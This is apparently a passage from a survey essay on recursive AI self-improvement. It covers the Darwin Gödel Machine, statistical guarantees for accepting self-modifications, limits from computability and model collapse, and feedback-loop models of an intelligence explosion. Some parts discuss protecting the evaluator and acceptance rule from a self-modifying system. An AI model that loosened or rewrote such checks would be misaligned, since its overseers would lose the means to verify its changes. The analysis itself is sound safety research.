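The Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) drops the requirement of proof. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to edit and run code. At each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. This agent examines logs of its performance on a coding benchmark, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. In the main experiment, scores fell twice along the lineage that led to the best agent.

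After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems from real software projects. In a separate experiment on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements included more precise editing tools and a procedure for making several attempts at a task and picking the best.

The language model did not change, and neither did the program that maintains the archive and chooses which agents to modify. Zhang and colleagues also assume that a better coder is better at improving its own code. They tested this by having the original agent make all the modifications. Progress tapered off quickly, which supports the assumption for the 80 iterations they ran. Improvements transferred unevenly between benchmarks. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's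 score, but the agent developed on Polyglot reached only 24.5% on SWE-bench.

### Limiting the risk of a bad change

Test scores depend partly on luck, so the risk of accepting a useless change grows with the number of tests. If a system tests 40 useless changes, each with a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 87%. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, therefore set a risk budget for the whole series of changes. With a budget of 5%, the first test may have an error rate of 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the third 0.42%, and so on. These error rates add up to no more than 5%, however many tests follow.

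If each test is valid given everything that happened before it, the probability of ever accepting a change that brings no improvement is at most 5%. There is therefore at least a 95% probability that the expected score on the chosen objective never falls. This guarantee covers only that objective, whereas the Gödel machine's target theorem covers all future reward. The guarantee also does not ensure progress, since a system that rejected every change would satisfy it.

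Later tests are stricter, so they need more evidence. Wu and colleagues give a formula for one simple test, under which about 9,500 test cases are enough to detect a five-point improvement with 90% probability on the first attempt, and about 14,700 are enough on the tenth. The size of the improvement matters more than the number of attempts, because a one-point improvement takes 25 times as many cases to detect as a five-point one. Wu and colleagues also prove that if the strength of the evidence from each attempt has a fixed limit, the system will almost certainly accept only finitely many changes.

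Their experiments show that the risk budget can require more testing than its benefits justify. In 2,000 runs of one experiment, a system adjusted the settings of a numerical integration method over 40 rounds. Accepting changes after a brief screening let through at least one useless or harmful change in 76.5% of runs. The risk budget eliminated these errors and raised the final success rate from 75.8% to 77.7%, but required about nine times as much testing. An ordinary 5% test for each change also eliminated the errors, with slightly less testing than the budget. In simulations with random effects, the budget led to fewer errors than the ordinary test, but nearly all the additional changes it rejected were harmless, and final performance was lower.

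The system also may not rewrite the evaluator, its access to the test data or the record of the budget. This is a much larger protected area than in a Gödel machine, which can rewrite its own proof checker.

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, propose TRUST, a method with a less strict criterion. It limits the expected share of accepted changes that are seriously harmful, so each acceptance allows later tests to be more lenient. They tested it on agents that revise the prompts, memory and workflows around a fixed language model, using two models and three benchmarks in reading comprehension and programming. They compared it with a greedy rule that accepted any change that scored higher on the validation examples. On average, 45.59% of the changes the greedy rule accepted brought no real improvement, compared with 2.78% for TRUST.

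The difference in final performance was much smaller. The average gain was 24.8 percentage points with TRUST and 23.6 with the greedy rule, which did better in two of the six combinations of model and benchmark. The greedy rule accepted many bad changes, but also 38% to 60% of the available real improvements, compared with 11% to 21% for TRUST. Two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine test accepted only three changes in total across all their runs.

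TRUST's mathematical guarantee is also far weaker than its measured result. With the experiments' settings, the guarantee is only that, on average, no more than 30% of accepted changes lower the true score by ten points or more. It also assumes a limit on the bias from reusing validation examples, and Gao and colleagues have no method for calculating that limit from data.

### When self-modification preserves learning

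A system that modifies itself can also change what kinds of patterns it is able to learn. In *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) ask when this undermines the guarantee that learning from examples will work. They use the standard definition of learnability, which requires that for any desired accuracy and confidence, some number of examples is enough, whatever distribution they come from.

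Their example is a program that labels numbers between −1 and 1 as positive or negative according to the sign of a polynomial. A polynomial of degree d can change sign up to d times, so it can match any labelling of d + 1 different points. The VC dimension of a class of models, a measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points the class can label in every possible way. The program raises the degree whenever this improves its score on the available data. With 100 different training points, degree 99 is enough to fit any labels, even ones assigned by coin flips, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the program will label new points correctly.

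Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying system keeps its guarantee of learnability exactly when all the classes it can reach, taken together, have finite VC dimension. In the example, each degree has finite capacity, but the combined capacity is infinite if the degree can rise forever. The proof applies a classical theorem about fixed classes to all the classes the system could reach.

Wang and colleagues propose accepting a change only if it improves the validation score by a sufficient margin and keeps the system within a fixed capacity limit. With high probability, every accepted change reduces the true error by at least a chosen amount, which also limits the number of changes. If the error starts at 30%, the best reachable error is 10% and each change must remove at least one percentage point, the system can accept at most 20 changes. The guarantee fails if the system can loosen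 the rule, so something has to protect the rule, and they do not claim to have solved that problem.

With infinite capacity, no guarantee covers every possible distribution, but learning can still succeed. Large neural networks often do much better than worst-case guarantees predict. The capacity limit can also rise as the system collects more data, though this gives a separate guarantee for each amount of data instead of a single guarantee for all amounts.

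The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. It gives no guarantee if the world changes, or if the system's own actions affect which data it sees, as happens when the system trains on its own output.

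## Arguments that self-improvement must stop or slow down

A system that can rightly trust its successors might still run out of improvements to make. Yampolskiy collects arguments for this from logic, computer science and physics, though he leaves open whether self-improvement must end.

### What "cannot solve" means

Yampolskiy's most direct argument is a proof by contradiction. Suppose a program R cannot solve a problem X, but rewrites its own code into a version that can. The rewriting could count as part of R's method of solving X, so R could solve X all along, which contradicts the assumption. Yampolskiy concludes that R can never make itself able to solve X or, more informally, that an agent that can produce a more intelligent agent must already be just as capable.

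The argument shifts between two meanings of "cannot solve". If the phrase means that R's present code fails to solve X in the time available, the assumption sounds plausible but leads to no contradiction, because a program can fail before a rewrite and succeed after it. The contradiction follows only if the phrase means that no process starting from R ever leads to a solution, even if R rewrites itself, and in that case the conclusion only repeats the assumption.

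Suppose a program has an hour for each puzzle, but its present method takes 100 hours. It spends 10 hours devising a method that takes half an hour, so it can now solve the puzzles in time. Over 100 puzzles, the rewrite cuts the total from 10,000 hours to 60, including the time spent devising the new method. If speed counts, the program has improved. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity and Intelligence* compares the informal version of the argument to inferring that Einstein's mother must have been a great physicist.

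### Description length and ability

In *Is there a model for RSI?* (2008), Matt Mahoney asked for a model in which agents improve themselves without outside information on how to do it. He later defined such a model as an endless series of programs, each of which writes the next and does better than the one before it at a fixed goal.

Mahoney proved that the algorithmic complexity of the nth program in a self-improving sequence grows no faster than log n. Anyone with the first program and the number n can reproduce the nth by running the first program, then the program it writes, and so on until the nth appears. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n bits, so a million generations add only about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a system could gain very little knowledge in practice.

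He also cites a stricter but false claim, that a Turing machine cannot output a machine more algorithmically complex than itself. McCabe (2008), in *Re: Is there a model for RSI?*, quotes a counterexample by Peter de Blanc, a machine that copies itself and adds one to a stored model number each time. It has infinitely many different descendants, but only finitely many programs are as short as the first machine's description, so some descendants must be more complex, though they are no better at anything.

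Mahoney's bound is correct, but description length is a poor measure of ability. A short program that contains the rules of checkers and tries every continuation will play perfectly, given enough time. It could write out a table of the best move in every position. The table would be enormous, but its algorithmic complexity would hardly exceed the program's, because the program generates it. The program would gain almost nothing by Mahoney's measure, but the table would let it answer at once instead of after a very long search. Conversely, a program that stores a billion random bits becomes far more complex without becoming more capable.

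A comment on *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* reduces the argument to the claim that a machine can build only machines it could simulate. The reply is that the new machine can run much faster than the simulation.

The bound also applies only to a system that receives no outside data. A system that reads a gigabyte of new data can gain up to 8 billion bits, compared with 20 from rewriting itself for a million generations.

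Yudkowsky accepts that the halting problem limits sealed systems. No program can tell, for every program, whether that program ever finishes, and a sealed system of a given complexity can do so only for programs up to about that complexity. He therefore expects that no sealed mind could work out the longest time a halting Turing machine with 100 internal states can run. But he thinks such a mind could, in principle, match the mathematics of a civilisation vastly larger than the visible universe.

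### What no program can compute or check

Rice's theorem extends the undecidability of the halting problem to properties of the functions that programs compute. If some computable functions have a property and others lack it, no program can decide, for every program P, whether the function P computes has that property.

Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide, for every program, whether it sorts correctly. For any program p, one can write a program q that first runs p and then sorts a list. Then q sorts correctly if and only if p finishes, so a perfect test for correct sorting would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Yampolskiy applies the theorem to systems that search through possible programs for a better version of themselves. These systems cannot have a test that correctly determines, for every candidate, whether it is very intelligent.

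But a self-improving system doesn't have to judge every program, because it can adopt only those it is able to check. Programmers have proved many particular sorting programs correct, for example. Yampolskiy agrees that programs designed for a specific goal avoid the problem. Schmidhuber adds that Rice's theorem concerns infinite domains, whereas a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited lifetime. The machine can find out whether a program finishes within a million steps by running it for that many steps. Finite checks can still be impossible in practice, since trying every 100-bit input would take more than 10^30 runs. The system will therefore miss some good changes, but Rice's theorem doesn't imply that it will miss them all.

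*A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves a similar limit on testing. No general method can take any two programs that always finish and produce a finite list of test inputs sure to reveal any difference between them. In the proof, one program always outputs 0, while the other outputs 1 on input t if some third program has finished within t steps. Running both programs on a complete list of tests would reveal whether the third program ever finishes. A complete list can be found when enough is known about the programs. For example, two polynomials of degree at most five that agree at six points agree everywhere.

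Lu also proves that self-modification never takes a system out of its computability class, the set of yes-or-no tasks that some program can perform with the same outside resources. However often a system rewrites its solver, its tests and its method of improvement, one fixed program can simulate the whole process. If the process always ends in a correct answer, that fixed program could already perform the task, so no amount of rewriting will solve the halting problem.

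An agent could still gain speed and skill within its class, as Lu points out. For example, an agent that stores every answer it works out can answer more and more questions immediately, though its class never changes. In one of Lu's experiments, a program learned a rule by querying a teacher and revised its own method of choosing queries. After the mix of inputs changed, it could be certain of 49.7% of the answers on average during learning, compared with 9.4% for a program whose method stayed fixed. A standard greedy method reached 53.2% and used far less computation than the self-revising program.

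Yampolskiy also argues that a system could not completely simulate itself, because the simulation would fill its memory and leave no room for the result. However, the system can judge a change without a complete simulation, by proving something about a single subroutine or running the new version on another computer. Yampolskiy also notes that changes involve trade-offs, since one version may be better at chess and another at poker. A utility function that gives each game a weight can rank the versions, but someone has to choose the weights.

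His worry that undetected bugs will accumulate over the generations is harder to answer. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, nearly half the changes that a greedy rule accepted brought no real improvement. Better tests reduce this risk but cannot remove it. The risk is a reason to expect failures, but it does not prove that every such process must fail.

### Hard problems and assumed barriers

Computational complexity theory studies how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, n. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in a polynomial number of steps, such as n² or n³. NP is the class for which a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Yampolskiy argues that if they do, some problems will always be only approximately solvable, and better solutions will come from more hardware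 rather than higher intelligence.

The second half of this argument doesn't follow. Hardness in this sense concerns the worst case, meaning that no fast method solves *every* instance of the problem exactly. A delivery company only needs good routes between its own addresses, and a cleverer method may find them. Better algorithms can also greatly speed up exact solutions in the worst case. Cutting the number of steps from 2^n to 1.5^n still leaves exponential growth, but it makes a problem of size 100 about three trillion times faster to solve.

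Some barriers are also only assumptions and may turn out to be false. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n numbers add up to zero, and standard methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and standard methods take about n³ steps. Under two standard hypotheses, no method can lower these exponents, but neither hypothesis has been proved.

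Disproving one of these assumptions might still bring little practical gain. Ignoring constant factors, a 3SUM algorithm with an exponent of 1.9992 instead of 2 would save about 1.6% of the steps for a billion numbers. It would not halve the work until the list had about 10^376 numbers, so it would be a galactic algorithm. An AI system could therefore disprove a major assumption about the limits of computation without making any computer noticeably faster.

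### Learning from its own output

In *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, Zenil (2026) studies generative models that train on their own output. A share α of each generation's training data comes from outside, and the model produces the rest. Zenil argues that two kinds of decay follow when the outside share vanishes.

One argument is that models lose variety when each generation learns from a finite sample of the previous generation's output. A phrase with a probability of one in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 phrases. If the next model only reproduces what was in its sample, the phrase never comes back.

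The other is drift, in which small random errors from each generation add up unless outside data keeps pulling the model back. Suppose each generation adds an error with a typical size of 1. If α stays at 10%, the typical total error settles at about 2.3. If α is 0, it reaches 10 after 100 generations and keeps growing. These figures assume that the error added in each generation doesn't shrink. If the sample doubled with each generation, the typical total would stay below about 1.5 even without outside data.

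The model would still learn nothing new about the world from larger samples because, as Zenil points out, training on a model's own output cannot add information about the original source of the data. But a system can get much better at using information it already has, as with the table of checkers moves.

The collapse results do not apply if α stays above some fixed positive level, which Zenil himself states as the main exception. The outside share can include human text, feedback from the environment, simulation results and answers checked by an external verifier. With such a lasting signal and enough capacity, the model converges to the true distribution of the data. If the data is human writing, the model only learns to imitate it perfectly. To surpass its sources, the model needs a signal that favours better results, as when AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and the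 rules determined the winner.

In his conclusion about superintelligence, Zenil assumes that increasingly autonomous systems would rely less and less on outside signals. But a system that works without people can still get outside signals from the results of programs and experiments it runs. Zenil objects that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended tasks, that learned verifiers decay too, and that models exploit simple ones. These are serious problems, but his own exception requires a lasting signal, not a perfect verifier. Chen and colleagues find that demonstrated self-improvement is stronger when the check on it is stronger, with formal proof checkers the strongest check and a model's unaided judgement of its own work the weakest.

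### Diminishing returns

Physics limits the speed, memory and energy use of computers. Yampolskiy concedes that present systems are probably very far from these limits, and that a process that stopped only when it reached them would still seem to produce superintelligence. Improvement could slow much earlier if each gain were harder to find than the last.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the possibility that returns are only logarithmic. In the version Yampolskiy reports, an investment of n yields a gain of log n, reinvesting that gain yields log(log n), and so on. If n is a million and the logarithms are to base 2, the gains are about 20, 4.3, 2.1, 1.1 and 0.1, and the process ends with a total of about 28. Yudkowsky does not claim that real returns follow this pattern. He proposes that each side in the debate specify its return-on-investment curve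 and say which historical observations would refute it.

A discussion under the blog post *Sustained Strong Recursion* mentions a different logarithmic law, in which the speed of improvement equals the logarithm of current ability. With natural logarithms and a starting ability of 2, ability reaches about 500 at time 100 and grows without limit. "Logarithmic returns" can therefore describe both a process that stops after five rounds and one that never stops.

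Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares the strength of the feedback with the rising difficulty of research:

R = χ·a / σ

Here a measures how strongly an increase in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research. The factor χ is the share of this gain that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and σ measures how quickly further progress becomes harder. A small gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, and its effects fade if R is below 1.

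Delay limits how quickly gains can build up. If R is 2 and an improvement takes six months to feed back into research, a small lead can at most double every six months. Adding researchers or computers raises that rate only if it increases R or shortens the cycle. Ord expects a period of faster-than-exponential progress to end when the cycle cannot get any shorter.

Several laboratories together can also sustain a loop that none could sustain alone. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's work, their combined R is 1.2.

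In Burtsev's basic model, σ rises without limit as research approaches the frontier of what current methods can achieve. This rising difficulty eventually pushes R below 1, which ends the period of amplification. A scientific breakthrough can move the frontier and start another.

The model's forecasts depend almost entirely on its inputs. Burtsev sets illustrative thresholds for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. Progress from the first to the second takes 72 years without feedback, 53 years with weak feedback that never brings R up to 1, and less than six months with the strongest feedback he considers. He acknowledges that no direct estimates exist for the strength of the feedback or for how quickly research becomes harder.

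In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose estimating the exponent p in the growth equation from records of power, bandwidth and benchmark scores. But Burtsev warns that the cause of growth cannot be identified from a capability curve alone, and may simply be higher spending.

### Evidence from AI research

Existing evidence on AI's role in AI research does not show the rate of return. Anthropic reports that Claude writes over 80% of the company's merged code, but this figure covers only one kind of work. According to Chen and colleagues' summary of the same account, the bottleneck is now choosing which research problems matter.

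The figure also doesn't measure how much faster research became. Even if AI did 80% of *all* the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only five times as fast.

Some benchmarks come closer by testing AI agents on machine-learning engineering, experiments and the replication of published research. Burtsev points out that they measure parts of the feedback loop, but not how improvements in AI's research ability affect the productivity of later development.

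A test of this kind measures ability on a fixed set of tasks, but the rate of return depends on how much each advance helps produce the next. To estimate that rate, researchers would have to give successive generations of models comparable tasks that none had seen before. They would also have to measure how much the resulting discoveries improved the next generation, and how much harder further discoveries had become.

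### Would self-improving systems converge?

Yampolskiy also suggests that all self-improving systems that aim at superintelligence will converge on the same design, whatever they start from. That design would be a practical approximation of AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which no real computer can run. He argues that if intelligence has an upper limit, different systems will reach it by different routes. To become faster, they will then shorten their code until they find the smallest program with that level of ability. He speculates that such systems could cooperate across cosmic distances without contact, because each could predict the others by simulating itself.

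It is doubtful that a system optimizing for speed would make itself smaller. In checkers, an enormous lookup table is faster than a short program, so such a system may have reason to grow. A system also has no general way to confirm that its code is the shortest possible, because no program can compute the algorithmic complexity of every object.

Yampolskiy names conditions under which his hypothesis fails. If intelligence has no upper limit, the systems may never converge. If several equally short programs have the maximum ability, different systems may settle on different ones. Systems that are not general intelligences may also stay different because each has adapted to its own environment.
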